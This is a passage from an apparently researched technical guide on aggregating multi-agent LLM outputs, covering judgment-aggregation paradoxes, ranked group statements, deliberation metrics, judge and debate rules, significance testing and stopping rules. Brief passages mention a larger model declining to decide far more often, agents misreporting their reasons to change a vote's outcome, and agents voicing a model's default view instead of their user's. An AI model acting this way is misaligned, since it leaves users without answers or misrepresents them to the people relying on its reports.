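| Agent 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for a court of three judges. The ranking cycle has the same structure. Majorities accept "the park is better than the library" and "the library is better than the clinic", and reject "the park is better than the clinic".

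An aggregator that reports each majority faithfully would write that the need is urgent, the costs are acceptable and the town shouldn't build. To write a coherent statement, it has to go against at least one majority, and a reader of the finished text can't tell which one. A judge instructed to weigh the reasoning may choose to build, while one instructed to respect the agents' decisions may choose not to. The procedures that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes give different results here:

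| Procedure | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the reasons and draw the conclusion | Build | Two of the three agents oppose it |
| Vote on the conclusion only | Don't build | The group gives no reasons |
| Settle the statements one by one, never contradicting an earlier result | Build only if both reasons come before the conclusion | The order can decide the outcome |
| Choose the consistent position closest to all the agents | A tie between the three agents' own positions | No decision |
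| Accept only what more than two thirds accept | Nothing | No decision and no reasons |

The two-thirds threshold can't produce this contradiction. Any three groups that each contain more than two thirds of the agents share at least one agent, and that agent would have to hold all the contradictory views. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can always give complete and consistent answers while counting agents equally and treating every statement the same way.

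Voting on the reasons also rewards misreporting. Agent 2 opposes the clinic but thinks the costs are acceptable. If it claims they aren't, it changes the majority on costs to "no" and stops the project.

The developer should decide whether to use a vote on the reasons or on the conclusion before seeing the judgments, because after that, choosing the procedure means choosing the result. Voting on the reasons makes more sense if the town has to justify its decision and apply the same standards next time. If residents care mainly about what the town builds, a vote on the conclusion follows their wishes more closely.

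### Ten ways to produce one group statement

Agents can avoid contradictions of this kind by ranking whole statements, each written by one author who can make the reasons fit the conclusion. Habermolt, a public website described by Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) in *HABERMOLT*, works this way. Each user's agent interviews the user, stores what it learns, and writes short opinions on the user's behalf. Any agent can read all the opinions on a question and propose a statement for the whole group. Every agent ranks the proposals, and the Schulze method picks the winner.

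Agents can join and add statements at any time, so existing rankings soon become incomplete. The software inserts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the agent that made the ranking updates it. The current winner can therefore depend partly on preferences that no agent has expressed.

Low and colleagues compared this system with nine alternatives on ten of the site's deliberations. The methods differ in who writes the statements and who chooses among them. In the simplest, one model reads all the opinions and writes a single statement, so no choice is needed. Some methods replace Schulze with Bradley–Terry, a statistical model that estimates each statement's strength from how often agents rank it above others.

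Two small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the results. For representativeness, each judge read an agent's opinion and its user's profile, then decided whether the statement or the single-pass baseline represented them better. The score is the share of comparisons that the statement won, counting only those where the judge made the same choice in both orders. For actionability, the judges gave 1 for a bare principle and up to 5 for text that could pass for legislation. Each cell gives GPT's score first and Claude's second:

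| Who writes | Who or what chooses | Representativeness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, baseline prompt | No choice | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | No choice | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model, told to find a strongly held position | No choice | 0.42 / 0.71 | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Agents on the live site | Agents' rankings, Schulze | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
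| Agents on the live site | Agents' rankings, Bradley–Terry | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model, 15 varied statements | Agents' rankings, Bradley–Terry | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| One model, several strong positions | Agents' rankings, Bradley–Terry | 0.14 / 0.23 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Agents, each starting from its own opinion | Agents' rankings, Bradley–Terry | 0.20 / 0.37 | 1.8 / 1.5 |
| Agents, each starting from its own opinion | A model picks the most acceptable of the top three | 0.23 / 0.42 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
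| Agents, each starting from its own opinion | The statement a model rates easiest to disagree with | 0.13 / 0.11 | 1.9 / 1.2 |

The live system with Schulze scored highest on representativeness with both judges. The pool of statements seems to matter more than the counting method, because Bradley–Terry scored nearly as well on the same rankings, while agents' rankings of other pools scored below the baseline. The live pool had also built up over weeks, so the comparison can't show whether its advantage came from the agents' authorship or the extra time.

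Low and colleagues conclude that representative statements tend to be vague and that agents don't recognise the more specific statement as theirs. Only GPT's scores clearly support this. GPT preferred the specific statement to the baseline in 26% of comparisons, while Claude preferred it in 87%. By Claude's scores, a single pass with the right prompt was almost as representative as the live system and far more actionable.

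A disagreement of that size makes it hard to trust either judge, and no user scored the statements. The wording of the judge's prompt also affected the scores. With an earlier version of the actionability scale, 95% of Claude's scores were 2, so the researchers had to write a more detailed scale.

Habermolt also provides little evidence that users accept what their agents write. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site, only eight revised an opinion, but the others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but the pattern suggests that some agents were giving the model's default view instead of the user's.

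### What consensus and judge scores miss

Without an answer key, developers often treat agreement as a sign of success, or ask a judge to rate the discussion. Both methods can miss how the agents reached their result. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had agents debate city planning and politics for up to five rounds. Some agents represented groups interviewed about housing in Miami, and others played US senators. Each round, every agent stated its position on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

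The researchers calculate four measures from how these positions change. Engagement measures how far agents move, giving more weight to well-argued changes. Responsiveness measures how often they move towards the rest of the group. The other two detect domination and early agreement.

To detect domination, the software gives an agent credit whenever another agent moves closer to its previous position. If $p_a$ is agent $a$'s share of all the credit and $A$ is the number of agents, then

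$$\text{asymmetry} = 1 + \frac{\sum_a p_a \ln p_a}{\ln A}.$$

This measure is 0 if three agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.42. A high value doesn't prove that anything went wrong, because an agent with the best argument also draws the others towards its position.

The balance measure is low if most of the disagreement disappears in one round, or if the disagreement repeatedly grows and shrinks. A debate scores 0.75 if its disagreement disappears in four equal steps, and about zero if it disappears all at once. The measure would flag the quick agreement in Shu's debates, which a final count of unanimous verdicts would not show.

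Pitre and colleagues then showed people 60 pairs of debates from each setting and asked which of the two was the better deliberation. The table shows how often each signal favoured the same debate, where guessing would score 0.50. The ranges cover three single-model groups and one mixed group:

| Signal | City planning | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.53–0.57 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Judge's score | 0.58–0.63 | 0.56–0.60 |
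| Even influence | 0.70–0.76 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Average of the four measures | 0.72–0.75 | 0.70–0.74 |

Consensus was little better than guessing. The four measures did better, but partly because the instructions told people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fair influence, which the measures track. Three of the four also rely on a judge model to rate the reasoning. The agents were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all much older than 2026 models.

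A test on 100 MMLU-Pro questions does not rely on human preferences. When the first majority was wrong, debates that scored well on the measures ended with the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for the other debates. Some of this gap is also unsurprising, because a group that never changes its answers scores zero for engagement and can hardly recover from a wrong first majority.

Agreement can also mean little because the agents never differed much. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 five-agent discussions of 12 topics from citizens' assemblies, run with 11 configurations of frontier models. The discussions were as respectful and well justified as human ones, but the agents began with about a third of the diversity of opinion found in human assemblies.

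Flechtner also measures whether participants who weigh the considerations alike end up with similar preferences. A group can score well while still disagreeing, if its members understand why they disagree. Discussion improved the agents' scores only slightly, and more on practical topics than on ethical ones. Telling agents to play different people didn't make their discussions develop the way human discussions do.

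### How a minority view disappears

Suppose seven of ten agents want a new clinic, and the other three want it only if the town adds a bus route. An aggregator may write that the group supports a new clinic. All ten agents could accept that sentence, but it leaves out the condition that matters most to three of them. A reader would
 have to compare the sentence with the original opinions to learn that anyone had raised the condition.

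A vote between "clinic" and "clinic with a bus route" would record the three dissenting votes, but the town would build the same clinic as after a 10–0 vote. If the same three agents lose ten decisions in a row, the minutes show 30% support for their side each time, but they get nothing. They can at least use the record to prove how often they have lost and ask for a different rule.

This kind of omission happens in practice. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, and asked participants whether they thought their view was in the minority. Every model tested represented the minority opinions less well than the others in its summaries. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that such summaries change with the order of the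 opinions. On factual questions, the council built by Wu and colleagues also tended to lose points that only one answer had made.

Synthesis doesn't always disadvantage minorities. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts a group statement from people's written opinions and revises it after they criticise the draft. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Its first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and its revisions tended to give minorities more weight. The chance to object probably explains much of this increase, since people whose point is missing from a draft have the most reason to complain.

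A developer can offer the same chance by returning the draft to every agent, or preferably to the people the agents represent, and asking which of their main points is missing. Publishing the vote on the final text, with a short statement from those who reject it, keeps the disagreement visible. The output can also be a map of opinions instead of a single statement. Low and colleagues describe Pol.is, which groups people by how they vote on many short statements and shows where the groups differ. In the clinic example, such a map would show the three agents and their bus route as a separate group.

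## Choosing a rule and testing it on your own task

When past questions have known answers, a developer can try several rules on them before choosing one. The choice depends first on whether software can tell that two answers match. If it can, a plain vote is possible. Otherwise, the main options are a judge, synthesis or a ballot among the agents.

| The task | A first rule to try |
|---|---|
| Answers match exactly, and agents are usually right | Majority vote on the first-round answers |
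| The answers are programs | Vote by behaviour, with hidden tests on the winner |
| Agents often split, and a reader can check their reasoning | Vote, with a judge for close votes |
| Agents are often unanimous and wrong | An outside check that covers unanimous answers too |
| Long answers, each with different good parts | Synthesis |
| One model is clearly stronger than the rest | That model alone, or a vote among several of its answers |
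| An attacker may control one agent | Vote on first-round answers, with a minimum winning margin |

The table is only a starting point, because the best rule can change with the model and the questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* compares a single answer, a vote among three and a debate, using two small models on two datasets. The vote did best in two of the four combinations of model and dataset, and the debate and the single answer did best in one each.

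### Running every rule on the same pools

Ji and colleagues recommend finding out first whether the agents produce a right answer at all, then whether the judge can recognise it, and only then which rule scores best. In practice:

1. Take about 200 labelled questions, such as the sample used to measure shared errors, and keep a second set for a final test.
2. Run the agents separately and save their first-round answers and reasoning.
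3. Sort the questions into three groups: the most popular answer is right, a less popular answer is right, or no agent is right.
4. Run every rule on the saved pools. If each rule gets new answers, a difference in score may come from the answers instead of the rule.
5. Compare the rules two at a time, question by question.

Suppose the company in the supplier case now knows which supplier was cheapest for each of 200 past purchases. Its five agents disagree on all 200. (A real sample would include purchases on which all five agree, but a vote and a judge always score the same on those.) The most popular answer is right for 130 purchases, a less popular one is right for 40, and no agent is right for the other 30.

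The company tests three rules. One is a plain vote. Another is a judge that keeps 90% of the correct majorities and finds 40% of the correct minorities. The third is a mixed rule, which calls the same judge only when fewer than four of the five agents agree. The table shows how many questions each rule gets right:

| Questions | Number | Vote | Judge | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular answer right, 4–1 vote | 90 | 90 | 81 | 90 |
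| Most popular answer right, closer vote | 40 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Less popular answer right, 4–1 vote | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Less popular answer right, closer vote | 30 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| No right answer | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 130 (65%) | 133 (66.5%) | 138 (69%) |

Sorting the questions is useful even before any judge runs, and here it shows that a perfect judge would score 85%. If the largest group were the questions that no agent answered correctly, the company should improve the agents before working on the rule. A test of synthesis should also have the aggregator answer the questions itself, without seeing the pool.

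Each rule's score should cover all the questions, including those it doesn't answer. In *DiscernBench* (2026), a strict majority vote among three agents can't settle cases in which all three disagree. The benchmark excludes those cases from the vote's scores and reports the share that remains. Without that share, a rule that skips hard questions would look better than it is.

Long transcripts can also distort a test. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) found that some debate transcripts had exceeded the models' input limit without producing an error. Fixing this brought debate from 1.8 points behind voting to a tie.

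### Could the difference be luck?

To compare two rules, count only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the rules are equally good, each of these is like a coin toss. With $b$ gains and $c$ losses, the probability of a result at least this lopsided is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. Statisticians call this the exact sign test. For the company's rules it gives:

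| Comparison | Gains | Losses | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge against vote | 16 | 13 | 0.71 |
| Mixed rule against vote | 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Mixed rule against judge | 9 | 4 | 0.27 |

The judge's lead over the vote could easily be due to chance, since two equally good rules would differ by at least this much 71% of the time. If, in every 100 questions, the judge gets 8 right that the vote gets wrong and 6.5 wrong that the vote gets right, a test showing those rates would need roughly 2,600 questions to reach significance at the usual 0.05 level.

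The mixed rule is more promising, but a $p$ of 0.08 is weak evidence. It's even weaker if the company tried several cut-offs and kept the best, because the formula is valid only for a rule chosen beforehand. The company should now fix the cut-off and test it on new questions. At the same rates, 400 questions would give 24 gains and 8 losses, and $p$ would be about 0.007.

The test also assumes that the questions are independent. If 20 of them concern the same contract, one misreading of it can produce 20 gains or losses. Farmanfarmaian built several sets of answers for each mathematics problem, then averaged the results for each problem before counting which method did better.

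### When to call the judge only on close votes

The mixed rule does better than the judge alone because a lone dissenter is seldom right in this sample. On the 4–1 votes, the judge corrects 4 answers and spoils 9. On the closer votes, it corrects 12 and spoils 4. The overruling condition therefore holds only for the closer votes.

A mixed rule can't correct an error that most agents share. *Statistical Scouting* includes one such rule, which starts a debate only when three sampled answers all differ. On questions that combine several facts, this rule beat the best fixed method by 1.3 points with Llama 3.1 8B and 1.7 points with Ministral 3 8B, but both gains could be due to chance.

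With Llama, debate corrected the vote on 47 questions, but the rule would have started a debate on only 16 of them. The detailed results imply that 17 of the 31 missed questions began with a unanimous wrong vote and 14 with a two-to-one split, so only the 17 showed no disagreement. The abstract says that 66% of helpful debates began with a unanimous wrong vote, but that figure appears to count all 31 questions, including the splits.

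If shared errors are severe enough, it's better to check unanimous votes first. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated when this happens for nine invented voters. Each voter is wrong 20% of the time on ordinary questions. On one question in ten, bad evidence misleads the whole panel, and each voter is then wrong 80% or 90% of the time. A checker that is wrong only 2% of the time can review about a quarter of the questions. The share of final answers that are wrong depends on which questions it reviews:

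| Voters wrong when the evidence is bad | No checks | Closest votes | Random questions | Votes where a check helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

In the second row, 24% of unanimous votes are wrong, so checking only close votes is worse than checking at random. These figures were calculated from a formula, not measured on language models, and they assume that the bad evidence doesn't mislead the checker. If the checker is always wrong when the evidence is bad, checking every question in the 80% case gives 11.80% errors, slightly more than with no checks.

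A developer can apply the same reasoning to a real panel by measuring error rates on labelled questions. At each vote margin, including unanimity, the developer subtracts the checker's error rate from the vote's, then uses the checks where the difference is largest. This requires labelling some unanimous answers, which are easy to skip because they look settled.

### Calls, waiting time and a single stronger model

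Agents that answer separately can run at the same time, so a vote of five takes only as long as its slowest agent. A judge or another round of debate has to wait for them. Suppose every call in the supplier example takes 10 seconds, and the agents and the judge cost the same per call. The company also tries one stronger model that costs three times as much per call and scores 68%. If 20 of the 30 questions without a right answer also had close votes, the mixed rule calls the judge on 90 of the 200 questions:

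| Method | Calls per question | Cost, in agent calls | Average wait | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stronger model | 1 | 3 | 10 s | 68% |
| Vote of five | 5 | 5 | 10 s | 65% |
| Judge on every question | 6 | 6 | 20 s | 66.5% |
| Mixed rule | 5.45 | 5.45 | 14.5 s | 69% |

The mixed rule gets two more questions right than the stronger model, but it costs 82% more and takes longer. Unless those two answers are worth a lot, the company should use the stronger model. It would have missed this better option if it had compared only the rules for combining its five agents.

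Published comparisons also show that combining answers can use many more tokens for little or no gain. On Ji and colleagues' medical questions, a vote among five answers used five times as many tokens as a single answer and scored 1.2 points higher. Adding a discussion and a judge used 10.7 times as many tokens as the single answer, for a gain of 2.3 points. In Bilgin and colleagues' tests on contract questions, a single GPT-5-mini scored 83.4%, while the best rule for combining three copies without a separate judge scored 80.6%.

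Counting only the tokens that models write can understate how much computation debate uses. Ferreira and colleagues compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote among nine separate answers. Averaged over 23 small models and four tests, the debate scored 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Both methods generated nearly the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the agents read one another's replies. It also took 1.6 times as long.

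A larger model isn't always a stronger baseline. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several systems the same evidence on 300 claims. A 9-billion-parameter model got 186 claims right. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got only 156 right, because it declined to decide far more often. A vote among five answers from the smaller model got 196 right. In another procedure, models proposed and audited findings, and replaced the smaller model's verdict when the findings held up. This got 195 right at a similar cost.

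Other research favours the single large model. Pavlíček and colleagues cite one study in which every multi-agent system built from an 8-billion-parameter model scored below a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family. In another, with equal limits on reasoning tokens, a single call was the best method or statistically tied with the best. Since results differ, a developer should test the single model on the same questions as the combination rules.

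### When to stop a debate

One or two exchanges are a sensible limit for a developer who does use debate. In Ferreira and colleagues' test of mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and stayed about the same through the fifth round. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that accuracy and unanimity had levelled off by the fourth round in a pilot on 50 science questions.

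*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping debates at round 3, after two exchanges, with continuing to round 14. Each debate had eight copies of one model, and each copy read two others' answers per round. With GPT-5.6 Luna, stopping early scored 0.7 to 4.0 points higher on three tests and used less than a quarter of the tokens. With GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, however, stopping early lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 91.3%.

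They also tested rules that stop when the answers settle. With GPT-4o-mini, these rules averaged 76.1% and 77.2% on five tests and used more tokens than always stopping at round 3, which averaged 77.3%.

Many systems stop as soon as the agents agree, but agreement can be temporary or wrong. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which two of three agents answer 17 in one round, but the majority then shifts to 13.

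Bilgin and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of agents that give answer $i$. Their rule stops the debate when $H$ falls below a threshold that rises with the number of agents. For seven agents and four options, the threshold is about 1.25. A 4–3 vote has an entropy of 0.99, so the debate stops with the leading answer only one vote ahead. A 4–1–1–1 vote has an entropy of 1.66, so the debate continues even though the leading answer is three votes ahead. This happens because the rule mainly measures how many different answers remain.

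A safer rule uses labelled questions to decide when to act and when to ask a person. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debate MMLU-Pro questions and give a probability for every option. Of 1,963 questions on which the agents first disagreed, 469 (23.9%) ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. Their method works as follows:

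1. Average the agents' probabilities for each option.
2. On each labelled question, record the average probability of the right answer.
3. Set the threshold so that about 95% of these values reach it. With 199 labelled questions, it is the tenth-lowest value.
4. On a new question, keep every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one does, return it. Otherwise, send the question to a person.

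If new questions resemble the labelled ones, the options kept will include the right answer at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds for a round chosen in advance, not for a debate that stops at the first round with one option left. It also doesn't mean that 95% of the returned answers are right.

At the end of the debate, the rule would have sent 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones to a person. A plain cut-off, which acts only if the top option averages at least 95%, caught nearly as many wrong answers (79.4%) and stopped fewer right ones (26.8%). The plain cut-off may be enough for many systems.

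Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a statistical test from the 1940s. After each round, a judge scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1. Labelled debates show how likely a score $s$ is when the debate ends right, $f_1(s)$, and when it ends wrong, $f_0(s)$. The software adds up the evidence over $R$ rounds:

$$\Lambda_R = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \ln\frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}.$$

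With target error rates of 5%, the debate stops when $\Lambda_R$ reaches 2.94 or −2.94, or after eight rounds.

In simulation, this rule needed about 2.5 rounds on average and reached the right verdict about agreement 98% of the time. But Morandi chose the simulated scores to produce a planned number of rounds, so the simulation doesn't show how well a real judge's scores work. The test with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 200 questions per dataset does:

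| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Calls per question | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, vote without debate | 94.4% | 3 | 12.0 |
| MMLU, five rounds | 93.8% | 15 | 52.5 |
| MMLU, stopping rule | 94.2% | 32 | 116.1 |
| GSM8K, vote without debate | 99.0% | 3 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K, five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 42.2 |
| GSM8K, stopping rule | 97.0% | 4.1 | 12.1 |

On MMLU, the judge's scores averaged 0.95 in debates that ended with a wrong answer and 0.93 in those that ended with a right one. The scores were almost useless as evidence of whether an answer was right, so nearly every debate ran to the limit. On GSM8K, the rule avoided most of the calls in a five-round debate, but a vote without debate used even fewer. With samples this small, differences of up to about 4.4 points could be noise.

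*Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to decide after each round whether to continue. The trained version uses fewer rounds, especially on easier questions. A developer without training data can treat a long debate as a sign that the answer may be wrong. Figures from Pitre and colleagues imply that debates ending after one round were right about 90% of the time, and longer ones only 45%. The longer debates probably had harder questions, so stopping them early wouldn't necessarily have helped.

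### Signs to watch in use

A rule that passed its test can get worse when a provider updates a model or users start asking different questions. Labelling a small random sample every month, including some unanimous answers, lets a developer look for these signs:

- Unanimity rises but accuracy doesn't. The agents may have started using the same source, or they may be seeing one another's answers before they vote. Measure the error correlation again and check how the software collects first-round answers.
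- The judge's overrulings are right less than half the time. Count only cases in which either the judge's answer or the majority's is right. Out of 50 such cases, 20 good overrulings could still be bad luck ($p$ = 0.20), but 17 probably aren't ($p$ = 0.03). Until someone has fixed the judge, return the vote.
- The judge's choices change more often when the answers change places. Repeat the order-swap test on a fixed set of pools, so that a change in the rate points to the judge and not to harder questions.
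- More replies are missing or unreadable, or more debates reach the round limit. Check the token limits first, then read some of the affected questions.
- The single stronger model catches up. Run it on each month's sample, because a new release may make the whole panel unnecessary.
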